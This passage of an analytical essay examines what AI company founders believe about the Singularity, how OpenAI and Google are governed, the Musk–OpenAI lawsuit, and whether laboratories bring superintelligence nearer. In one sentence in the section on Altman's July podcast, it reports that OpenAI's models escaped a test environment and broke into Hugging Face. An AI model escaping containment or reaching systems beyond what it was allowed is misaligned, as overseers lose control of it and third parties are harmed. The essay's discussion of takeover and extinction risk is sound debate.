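Larry Page's own statements are better evidence of what Google's founders thought than the company's sponsorships. In 2000, when Google was two years old, he told an interviewer that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of the company. In 2007 he told a scientific conference that some people at Google were really trying to build it, and that it was not as far off as most people believed.

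It is harder to tell whether Page wants a Singularity, because the main evidence comes from people who disagree with him. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a long argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe, and that people should let digital minds be free rather than try to stop or enslave them. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Musk has given a similar account. Page has not given his own version in public, and he might have been trying to provoke Musk more than stating a considered view. If the accounts are right, he wanted a Singularity even if it left biological humans behind, a position that none of the other leaders discussed here openly takes.

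Sergey Brin has changed his mind about how soon AI will surpass human intelligence. He said in 2004 that people would be better off with an artificial brain smarter than their own, but he did not expect to get one soon. At Davos in January 2017 he admitted that he had ignored Google's research on neural networks, explaining that everyone who studied computer science in the 1990s had learned that AI didn't work. He returned to work at Google after the release of ChatGPT. In a February 2025 memo to staff he wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week.

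### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Legg has held nearly the same forecast longer than any other head of research at a large laboratory. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on how to define and measure machine intelligence. By about 2009 he thought the most likely date for human-level AI was in the mid-2020s, and he gave even odds of it arriving by 2028. He still gave the same odds in 2023, after many other researchers had brought their forecasts forward by decades because of LLMs.

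In a 2011 interview for the web forum LessWrong, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century. The interviewer asked how likely humanity was to die out within a year of human-level AI if nothing had been done to make it safe. Legg said that it might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He expected human-level AI to arrive and was working towards it at DeepMind, which was then less than a year old.

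Hassabis has moved further. In early 2015, when DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, he told reporters that the technology people needed to worry about was still decades away. Ten years later he expected AGI within five to ten years. By August 2026, Axios reported, he had declared that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". That month he gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and concentrate on the future of AGI. His metaphor allows for a long wait, but it is striking from someone who used to discourage this kind of talk and had no need to follow Altman and Musk in using the word.

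### Sam Altman

Altman has expected superhuman AI for more than a decade, though his fear of it has risen and fallen. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, he published a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence and another on what to do about it. Both appear in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

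In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, usually between 2025 and 2075. They had once called this the Singularity but now avoided the word, perhaps because it implied a single moment and the change looked gradual. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, since people already took direction from their phones and no single person understood the algorithms behind them. He doubted anyone could stop it. If humans and machines remained two species, he expected them to fight for dominance, so he thought a merge was probably the best case. It could involve electrodes in the brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. The alternative was for humanity to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer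 and hands over to the main system.

Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman had replaced the traditional Singularity, in which machines improve so quickly that forecasting becomes pointless, with a merge in which human intelligence speeds up as well. The merge assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them. This is a fair criticism of Altman's essay as a prediction, though he was mostly arguing about what people should aim for.

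Even a successful merge would not reassure everyone. Altman said in January 2023 that the good case for AI was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy, while the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that his good case would also end humanity, because humans as they now exist would disappear into the machines. Whether this counts as extinction depends on what makes someone human. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements, Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is the very definition of humans. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same collection that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Nobody has a test that would settle this, and the testimony of someone who had already merged might not be reliable.

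Altman's forecasts grew more definite as OpenAI's models improved. Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* quotes and annotates a September 2024 essay in which Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", without giving a probability. Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and three thousand would be late 2032.

Nine months later, Altman (2025) gave his fullest account of the Singularity in *The Gentle Singularity*. He began by saying that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He predicted that systems that could find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which turned out to be right, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. Scientists were already telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive. Because they could use it to build better AI, he called this "a larval version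 of recursive self-improvement". He also described a physical loop in which people would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots could then mine, drive and run factories to make more robots, chips and data centres.

This Singularity is gentle because of how people experience it. Altman argued that people soon get used to wonders, so someone amazed that an AI can write a paragraph is soon asking when it will write a novel. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of any quantity with a constant doubling time. If it doubles every year, the next year's growth always equals the total so far.

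He was less serene on a podcast six weeks later, where he said, "No one knows what happens next," according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. He has also been inconsistent about the merge. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was backing a brain-computer interface company that Altman had co-founded and that hopes to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. On May 1, according to The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". That sounds much like IBM's principle of augmentation, and The Nation treats it as a retreat from the 2017 essay, meant to calm people worried about their jobs. That reading may be partly right, but a brain implant could also count as a tool that elevates people, so the two positions don't strictly conflict.

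### "In the singularity" and "on the eve"

In late July 2026 Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He said he had waited for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that people at OpenAI used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". The episode came out a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

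The break-in did not prove him right. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson says that losing control of AI is only part of a Singularity, and that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI's models were working on a task people had given them, and the company could still shut them down. Jackson's criteria are stricter than most definitions, because an intelligence explosion could happen among machines that obeyed every instruction. A stronger objection is that people still directed AI research, so Good's loop had not closed.

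A month later Altman stressed how slowly the world was changing. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of a long interview, reports that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023, and that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He gave himself as an example, since he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still opened his emails, copied and pasted, and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years. He also said he feared that people would lose control of AI, and that efforts to prevent this would concentrate power in a few hands.

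Then, in a podcast released on December 6, he said that "the SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, this contradicts his July statement that the singularity had already started. But Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave the word different meanings, and both statements might be true under one of them.

If the Singularity is an intelligence explosion, as Good meant, Altman was wrong in July and may be right in December. The loop of self-improvement that Good described had not closed in July, and in December Altman himself still spoke of full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had pushed.

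Vinge's meaning, in which the Singularity begins where forecasts fail, gives the same result. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes Altman as saying that it is hard to have strong intuitions about what much smarter models could do, or whether a given advance would otherwise have taken a hundred years or a thousand. Yet in the same conversation Altman predicted that the common cold would disappear and that people in 20 or 30 years would not believe how bad life is today. Those forecasts may be wrong, but Altman would not make them if he thought he had reached the opaque wall that Vinge described.

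Kurzweil's meaning comes closest to making both statements true. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual change with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil's curve is also smooth, with no clear boundary. A person can be well into the acceleration and still have most of it ahead, so "in" and "on the eve of" can loosely describe the same position. But both descriptions would have been about as true in 2017, when Altman said that the merge had already started. Kurzweil avoids this problem by naming a date, 2045, which makes even "on the eve of" premature.

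Altman's "event horizon" of 2025 is easier to reconcile with what he said in December than with what he said in July. In physics, the event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in. A traveller could be past the horizon and still on the eve of the singularity. But that traveller could no longer turn back or stop, whereas in December Altman was asking for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go.

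He probably uses the word loosely and meant different things by it. In July he was talking about living through a time he had long imagined, and in December about what might happen if AI took over AI research. His change in mood is more informative than his change of preposition. In July he called the prospect "awesome for the world". In December he called himself a natural accelerationist, but said with regret that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement going well was "not super-high", and thought that people would need to remain able to understand what AI was doing. He did not think any limit had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too, so he still holds the hope expressed in the 2017 essay.

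### Elon Musk, Masayoshi Son and Mark Zuckerberg

Musk used the bootloader image three years before Altman. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* says that if he is right, humanity's purpose would be to start up a godlike mind and then watch. Also in 2014, Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. He has said that he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, and he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he didn't trust Page with the technology.

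Musk still says AI might destroy humanity, but he no longer tries to avoid developing it himself. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. He launched xAI that July. Two years later, presenting a new Grok model, he said that superhuman AI would probably be good for people, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Axios reports that he has said since January 2026 that the Singularity is here. In August he gave the reason that AI was "already superhuman at many things". A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, so this doesn't show that a Singularity has begun under any of the three meanings.

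Masayoshi Son, who founded the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is the most enthusiastic of these founders and executives. In 2017 he told a telecommunications conference in Barcelona that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, and he said he was raising money quickly because the Singularity was coming. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people would arrive in about ten years, which moved his date from about 2047 to about 2034, and that he believed he was born to bring it about. The figure of 10,000 has no clear meaning. IQ compares people on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, and no test could measure it. Son is clearly serious, though, since SoftBank has become one of OpenAI's largest investors.

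Zuckerberg came to these ideas late and seldom uses the word "Singularity". In July 2017 he said that people who talked up doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In 2024 he still doubted that there would be a sudden takeoff, because laboratories would run short of electricity and power plants take years to build. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. He now shares the forecast of the people he criticised in 2017, though he does not share their main fear, that AI will cause a catastrophe.

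### Dario Amodei and "the AI exponential"

Amodei expects most of what other people mean by the Singularity but rejects the word. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he criticised the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He argued that experiments on cells and animals and the building of factories take time, and that laws and habits slow everything else down. He predicted instead that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold acceleration.

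Axios reports that Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". Strictly, this is a weaker claim than a Singularity, because an exponential has a constant doubling time, whereas in an intelligence explosion the doublings get shorter. But Axios also reports that Anthropic says Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. If that led to faster progress, as the company expects, the curve would no longer be an exponential. The term therefore makes Amodei's forecasts sound more cautious than they are.

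He is openly afraid, and has put the chance that things go very badly at around 25 percent. In a January 2026 essay quoted by *Fortune*, he compares the document that sets out Claude's intended character to "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". The comparison implies that the child will outlive and outgrow the parent, which is more or less what Good predicted. Altman described a different worry to *Fortune* in September. Without naming a company, he said he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, because their model is "a nice guy".

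### Gordon Moore, Paul Allen and Bill Joy

Like Arvind Krishna, Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, thought that the enthusiasts were wrong. Kurzweil had relied heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. But when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked well-known technologists in 2008 when the Singularity would occur, Moore answered "never". He admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way, but suggested that being human involves much more than intellect, including the use of one's hands, and he couldn't see how machines would close the whole gap. Robots are still far behind chatbots, which might slow the building of robots and factories. But software can improve software without hands, so Moore's reason doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

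Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a more developed argument in an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that a Singularity might happen one day but expected people still to be wondering about it at the end of the century. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because writing software as capable as a brain would require a scientific understanding of how thinking works. They said this understanding comes slowly and gets harder to advance, because each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain. They called this the "complexity brake". In the growth model of AI improving AI, it amounts to a high β.

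Allen died in 2018, before LLMs showed which part of his argument was weak. Developers could produce a good deal of thinking without understanding it, by training large networks that learned their own methods from text. Nobody can yet explain in detail how those networks work. The complexity brake may still be real, but it would now apply to finding better training methods. It is the best reason to expect that an intelligence explosion would stall. Although Allen doubted a Singularity, he spent hundreds of millions of dollars on institutes for brain science and AI, whose work could help bring one about.

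Bill Joy, by contrast, took the forecast seriously and was horrified by it. He was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He had started thinking about the subject after a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and realised that his own work might be helping to build technology that would replace humanity. He feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required the resources of a large state, these technologies might come to be used by small groups, and some of their products could copy themselves.

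He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. Kurzweil asked in reply whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that useful treatments had been cancelled because somebody might misuse the same science. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on AGI would fail because governments couldn't check who was obeying it, since AI research has many harmless uses and is easy to hide. His objection was stronger when a powerful AI program could run on a few ordinary machines. Training a frontier model now takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, which is much harder to hide, although cheaper training methods could make it easy again.

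## Whether founders' beliefs change what companies do

The claim that founders' beliefs explain what these companies do rests on three premises: the founder sincerely holds a Singularity view, the founder has the power to act on it, and the company then does something that a rival without such a founder would not have done. The last premise needs its own evidence, because a company whose founder has both the belief and the power may still do the same things as its rivals.

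### What the founders wrote in private

Public talk of superintelligence is weak evidence of sincerity because it attracts money and staff. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI produced better evidence by making years of emails, messages and private notes public. Musk alleged that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. This fits the blog posts he had published that February, but the email was also partly a sales pitch, because he was trying to recruit a rich man who was worried about AI. Musk's fear seems real. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in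 emails from 2016* quotes him as telling Brockman, in an exchange about salaries, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

The most convincing document is an email that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, when the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's most famous achievement at that point was a program that played a video game. Sutskever and Brockman were risking the loss of their main donor over a machine that didn't exist, which is hard to explain unless they thought they might build it. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, so even close colleagues were unsure of his motives. They admitted that the prospect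 of financial returns had been driving their own decisions.

Brockman's notes to himself are blunter about money. In 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports. The judge thought the notes could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's fraud claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts, in which Brockman also writes that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Each side picked the passages that suited it. But the argument only requires that founders believe what they say about AGI, and they can believe it while also wanting to get rich from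 it.

Musk's spending is harder to reconcile with the sincerity premise. In 2015 he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He put in $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about 4 percent of the announced sum. Brockman's notes from November 2017 raise the question of why Musk was saving his money for Mars if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. One answer is that Musk believed in AGI but not in OpenAI. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant, without a dramatic change in its resources, at "0%. Not 1%."

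The trial did not settle who had been honest, because neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

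### Who can overrule a founder

Mark Zuckerberg has the most secure position of any founder discussed here, because Meta has a class of shares with ten votes each and he owns nearly all of them. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has a majority when 10f is greater than 1 − f. This happens when f is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta, which by the same formula gives him about 60 percent of the votes, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

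Larry Page and Sergey Brin also hold ten-vote shares, and together they have slightly more than half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai runs the company, and the founders' votes work mostly as a veto. Demis Hassabis has had less formal power than any of them since 2014, when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google. They spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

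OpenAI began with no shares, so nobody could control it through ownership. In a November 2015 email reproduced by OpenAI (2024), Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Two years later the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but not on who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Under one draft he would "unequivocally" have had control at the start, but would eventually have appointed only four of 16 directors. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would give up control. OpenAI rejected his terms, and he left the board in February 2018.

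In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. The directors had complete formal control of the company, but they could not stop its staff and main investor from leaving.

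Altman may have had the power that week to keep OpenAI on its course but not to reverse it, although the week is usually taken as proof of his power. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his return protected that sale. He probably could not have counted on the same 700 signatures if he had wanted to stop training frontier models.

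OpenAI removed the profit caps in October 2025, when it restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion in January 2026. The foundation therefore has roughly the old board's formal power, but it also has a fortune that depends on the company's growth.

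### Laboratories without customers

The effect of founders' beliefs is easiest to see when a company starts. When Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, no customer was asking for AGI, and most academics avoided the term. OpenAI had no product to sell when it was founded in 2015. Founders who considered only demand would not have started either laboratory.

Belief also made good researchers cheaper to hire. In early 2016 OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year, plus some stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, while Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Shared purpose can't explain the whole gap, and OpenAI still had to compete on pay. It had raised salaries by $100,000 the day after its launch to fend off counteroffers from DeepMind. Still, few ordinary start-ups could have hired such people at that price.

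Fear of AGI also led people to start competing laboratories, and three of today's leading ones exist because their founders did not trust an earlier one. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't want Google to build AGI first. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety. Musk, by then an opponent of Altman, launched xAI in 2023.

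Much of the progress in AI would have happened without these founders. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 AI chips, when OpenAI had 600. Google's researchers published the transformer that year, having invented it independently of OpenAI. But Google was slow to turn its language models into products. It had a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public, then declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI probably brought the race in chatbots forward by a year or more, though there is no way to test this.

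Google's caution is also a problem for the simple argument that founders' beliefs change what companies do. Page had wanted to build an ultimate AI since 2000, and he and Brin could outvote all the other shareholders. Yet a smaller company without Google's chips or voting structure moved first.

OpenAI's advantage as a small group of believers didn't last. Sutskever told Musk that July that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware, a huge sum for a nonprofit. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much in under five days. Once progress depended on so much money, the founders had to offer investors a return regardless of their own beliefs.

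### Ray Kurzweil at Google

In December 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, as a director of engineering. Kurzweil had asked Page to invest in a company he wanted to start, but Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. His task was to help computers understand ordinary language.

His team's best-known product suggested short replies to emails. Google had introduced the feature, Smart Reply, in 2015, and Kurzweil's group built a more efficient version for Gmail in 2017. The software turned an incoming message and each possible reply into lists of numbers, then offered the replies whose numbers best matched the message's. In 2018 the group used similar methods for Talk to Books, which compared a user's question with every sentence in more than 100,000 books. The group also helped make the Universal Sentence Encoder, a free tool that let programmers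 compare sentences by meaning.

This work was useful and improved machines' command of language. But a search company had good reason to fund it without believing in a Singularity. IBM was also working on language, and its managers had no such belief. Kurzweil had decades of experience with speech recognition and reading machines for the blind, so Page could have hired him for that alone. Other teams at Google developed the transformer, which mattered far more.

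### Google's August 2026 reorganisation

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind. Axios called the upheaval the clearest institutional evidence yet that AI's architects expect something extraordinary. The memos sent to staff that day, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), partly support this. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

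Nolan (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reporting that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Engineers blamed Google for not prioritising coding in the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. One engineer said that when something isn't working, Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation.

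Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also gives the delays and departures as background, along with resignations over a Pentagon contract. News of Jeff Dean's departure came out the same day, but Google said the two events were unconnected. It also denied that power was shifting from London to its California headquarters.

Perhaps not much changed. The Information's *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argues that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer who took over, was already running DeepMind day to day. He had reported directly to Pichai for 14 months, since an earlier promotion described in Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

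These accounts are compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to go just as Google wanted more control over its models. The division of duties is more informative than the motives. Kavukcuoglu received Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis now advises on models and research, and has more time for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. If Google had reorganised around an approaching Singularity, it would presumably have given the person in charge of AGI strategy more staff and chips, but the memos mention neither.

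The move is therefore evidence that Hassabis is sincere, assuming he made it freely, but it is poor evidence that his belief changes what Google does.

### Does the job produce the belief?

Founders may talk about superintelligence because of their position, whatever they personally believe. Barkett (2026) argues this in detail in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, which compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, although Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and sounds like science.

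In the "self-exemption move", a writer disowns hype and then produces it. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. In "teleological naturalization", a writer presents AGI as the next step in history, although it results from choices by companies and investors. Altman does this by listing the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and then the Intelligence Age.

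"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and immediately giving it an optimistic reading. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means making the writer's company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Amodei describes a future that only powerful AI can bring, barely mentions Anthropic, and leaves out its revenue and competitors.

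Rivals with different personalities and attitudes to risk have good reasons to sound different. Their essays still share the same underlying structure, so Barkett infers that their companies' shared position shapes their visions, and that personality and strategy can't fully explain the similarity. Both companies are building an expensive and possibly dangerous technology with little established regulation, and each needs a story that makes its authority look natural.

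Two essays provide little evidence for this claim. Barkett grants that imitation, coordination or market pressure may explain part of the similarity between them, and that his method can't show whether they persuaded readers. He also limits his claim to companies in positions like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and has no similar company without such an essay to compare them with. He drew his four categories from the same texts he applies them to, so a fairer test would ask other readers to apply them to new essays.

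One of the matches also looks forced. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman is a sentence in which Altman admits that the story won't be entirely positive. He is conceding a risk there, not denying that he is a prophet, so the sentence belongs under qualified acknowledgment. Altman and Amodei also aren't independent of each other, because Amodei worked at OpenAI for more than four years.

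Kurzweil provides a comparison missing from the study. He ran no frontier laboratory in 2005, yet *The Six Epochs* placed the Singularity in a sequence that begins with physics and chemistry and continues through life, brains and technology. This suggests that placing the Singularity in a long history comes with the belief, or with the kind of essay, and doesn't require running a laboratory. Altman had also published his fears about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed. People who expect superintelligence are more likely to found companies to build it, so position and belief would go together even if position had no influence on belief.

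Zuckerberg's career fits Barkett's theory better. In 2024 he doubted that there would be a sudden takeoff, and in 2025 he announced that superintelligence was in sight. His control of Meta did not change in that time, but the technology and the competition did. He may have learned from the evidence, but he reached his new belief at about the time Meta needed it to recruit researchers.

Companies in similar positions don't always act alike, however. Nolan reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made comparable deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic's convictions about weapons are not beliefs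 about the Singularity, and a reputation for principle may have helped it with other customers. But it gave up a large buyer that its closest rival was willing to serve.

### Before revenue and after

A founder's belief matters most before there is revenue, because it then determines whether the company exists. Suppose a laboratory would cost $1 billion and be worth $100 billion if it succeeded. An investor who puts the chance of success at 1 percent expects to break even. One who puts it at half a percent expects to lose half the money, and one who puts it at 5 percent expects to get back five times the investment. In 2010, and still to a large extent in 2015, most investors would probably have put the chance below 1 percent, so the money came from people with unusual views. Once paying customers cover the costs, sceptics will invest too.

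The need to earn revenue can also divert founders from acting on their beliefs about AGI. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that building a product from scratch would "steal focus from AI research". In 2026, Google's engineers complained that the company had looked after its existing products and neglected coding, the ability most useful for automating research.

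Belief still has some influence after that, mainly over things customers don't ask for. Zuckerberg can spend Meta's advertising income on self-improving AI even if shareholders object, which a founder with weaker control could not do. A founder may also want to stop, but stopping gets harder as the company grows. In 2015 Altman could have prevented OpenAI's founding just by changing his mind about whether AI was inevitable. By 2023 OpenAI had customers, investors and hundreds of employees with shares to sell, and its directors could not even replace the chief executive.

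## The argument that companies are bringing the Singularity about

A company can bring the Singularity nearer even if its founder's beliefs make no difference to what it does. The support reading of the companies' work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company advances technology that bears on the Singularity.
2. Its work brings a Singularity nearer than it would otherwise be.
3. The people who run the company know this.
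4. Therefore the company supports the Singularity.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "supports" means that the company knowingly contributes to a Singularity, but not if it means that the company endorses one. An airline's managers know that their flights warm the climate, but nobody thinks they favour a warmer climate. They accept the warming because they want to sell tickets.

One way to tell whether a company endorses a Singularity or only contributes to one is to ask what it would do if it could earn the same money without bringing a Singularity nearer. An airline would gladly switch to a clean fuel that cost no more. IBM would presumably make a similar switch, since it never aimed at a Singularity. OpenAI couldn't do so without giving up its declared goal of an automated AI researcher, which is good evidence that it endorses something close to a Singularity.

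### A chip supplier, a worried laboratory and a publisher

Nvidia's chips train most frontier models, so it clearly advances the technology. It may do more than any single laboratory to bring a Singularity nearer, because the laboratories have close rivals and nobody could quickly replace Nvidia's output. Jensen Huang presumably knows this. In March 2024 he said that AI might do better than most people on a wide set of tests within five years. But Nvidia can contribute knowingly without wanting a Singularity, since it would earn just as much from customers who ran chatbots forever, provided that they bought as many chips.

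Anthropic's managers can't claim they didn't know that AI might come to build itself, because the company has published essays and measurements on the subject. Its warnings don't reduce its contribution either, since engineers who worry about AI can train a model just as good at AI research as engineers who don't. Its defence is mostly about timing. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. If that is right, Anthropic brings a Singularity only slightly nearer and may make it go better. The company does endorse a safe kind of Singularity, but that doesn't mean it welcomes the kind it warns about.

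Google contributed when its researchers published the transformer in 2017. They presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and within a year OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it. Publication gave the method to every rival at once, so it probably sped up AI more than a secret improvement of the same size would have. There is no sign that Google's managers knew how much the method would matter, or that IBM's did when its speech researchers published their statistical approach to language decades earlier. A laboratory that published a way to automate AI research today could not claim to be unaware of the consequences.

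### The objection that rivals would have done the work anyway

The premise about timing is the hardest to defend. If the leading laboratory is four months ahead of the next one, each advance would have come about four months later without it, so even a laboratory with many firsts may have brought a Singularity only slightly nearer. Somebody else would probably have found a design similar to the transformer within a few years, since researchers had been using attention, its central idea, in translation since 2014. Altman made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI.

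The calculation holds only if the rivals would have moved at the same pace, which is doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded out of distrust of an earlier laboratory, and ChatGPT pushed Google to move faster. A laboratory's contribution includes the work it prompts others to do, which can matter much more than a lead of a few months.

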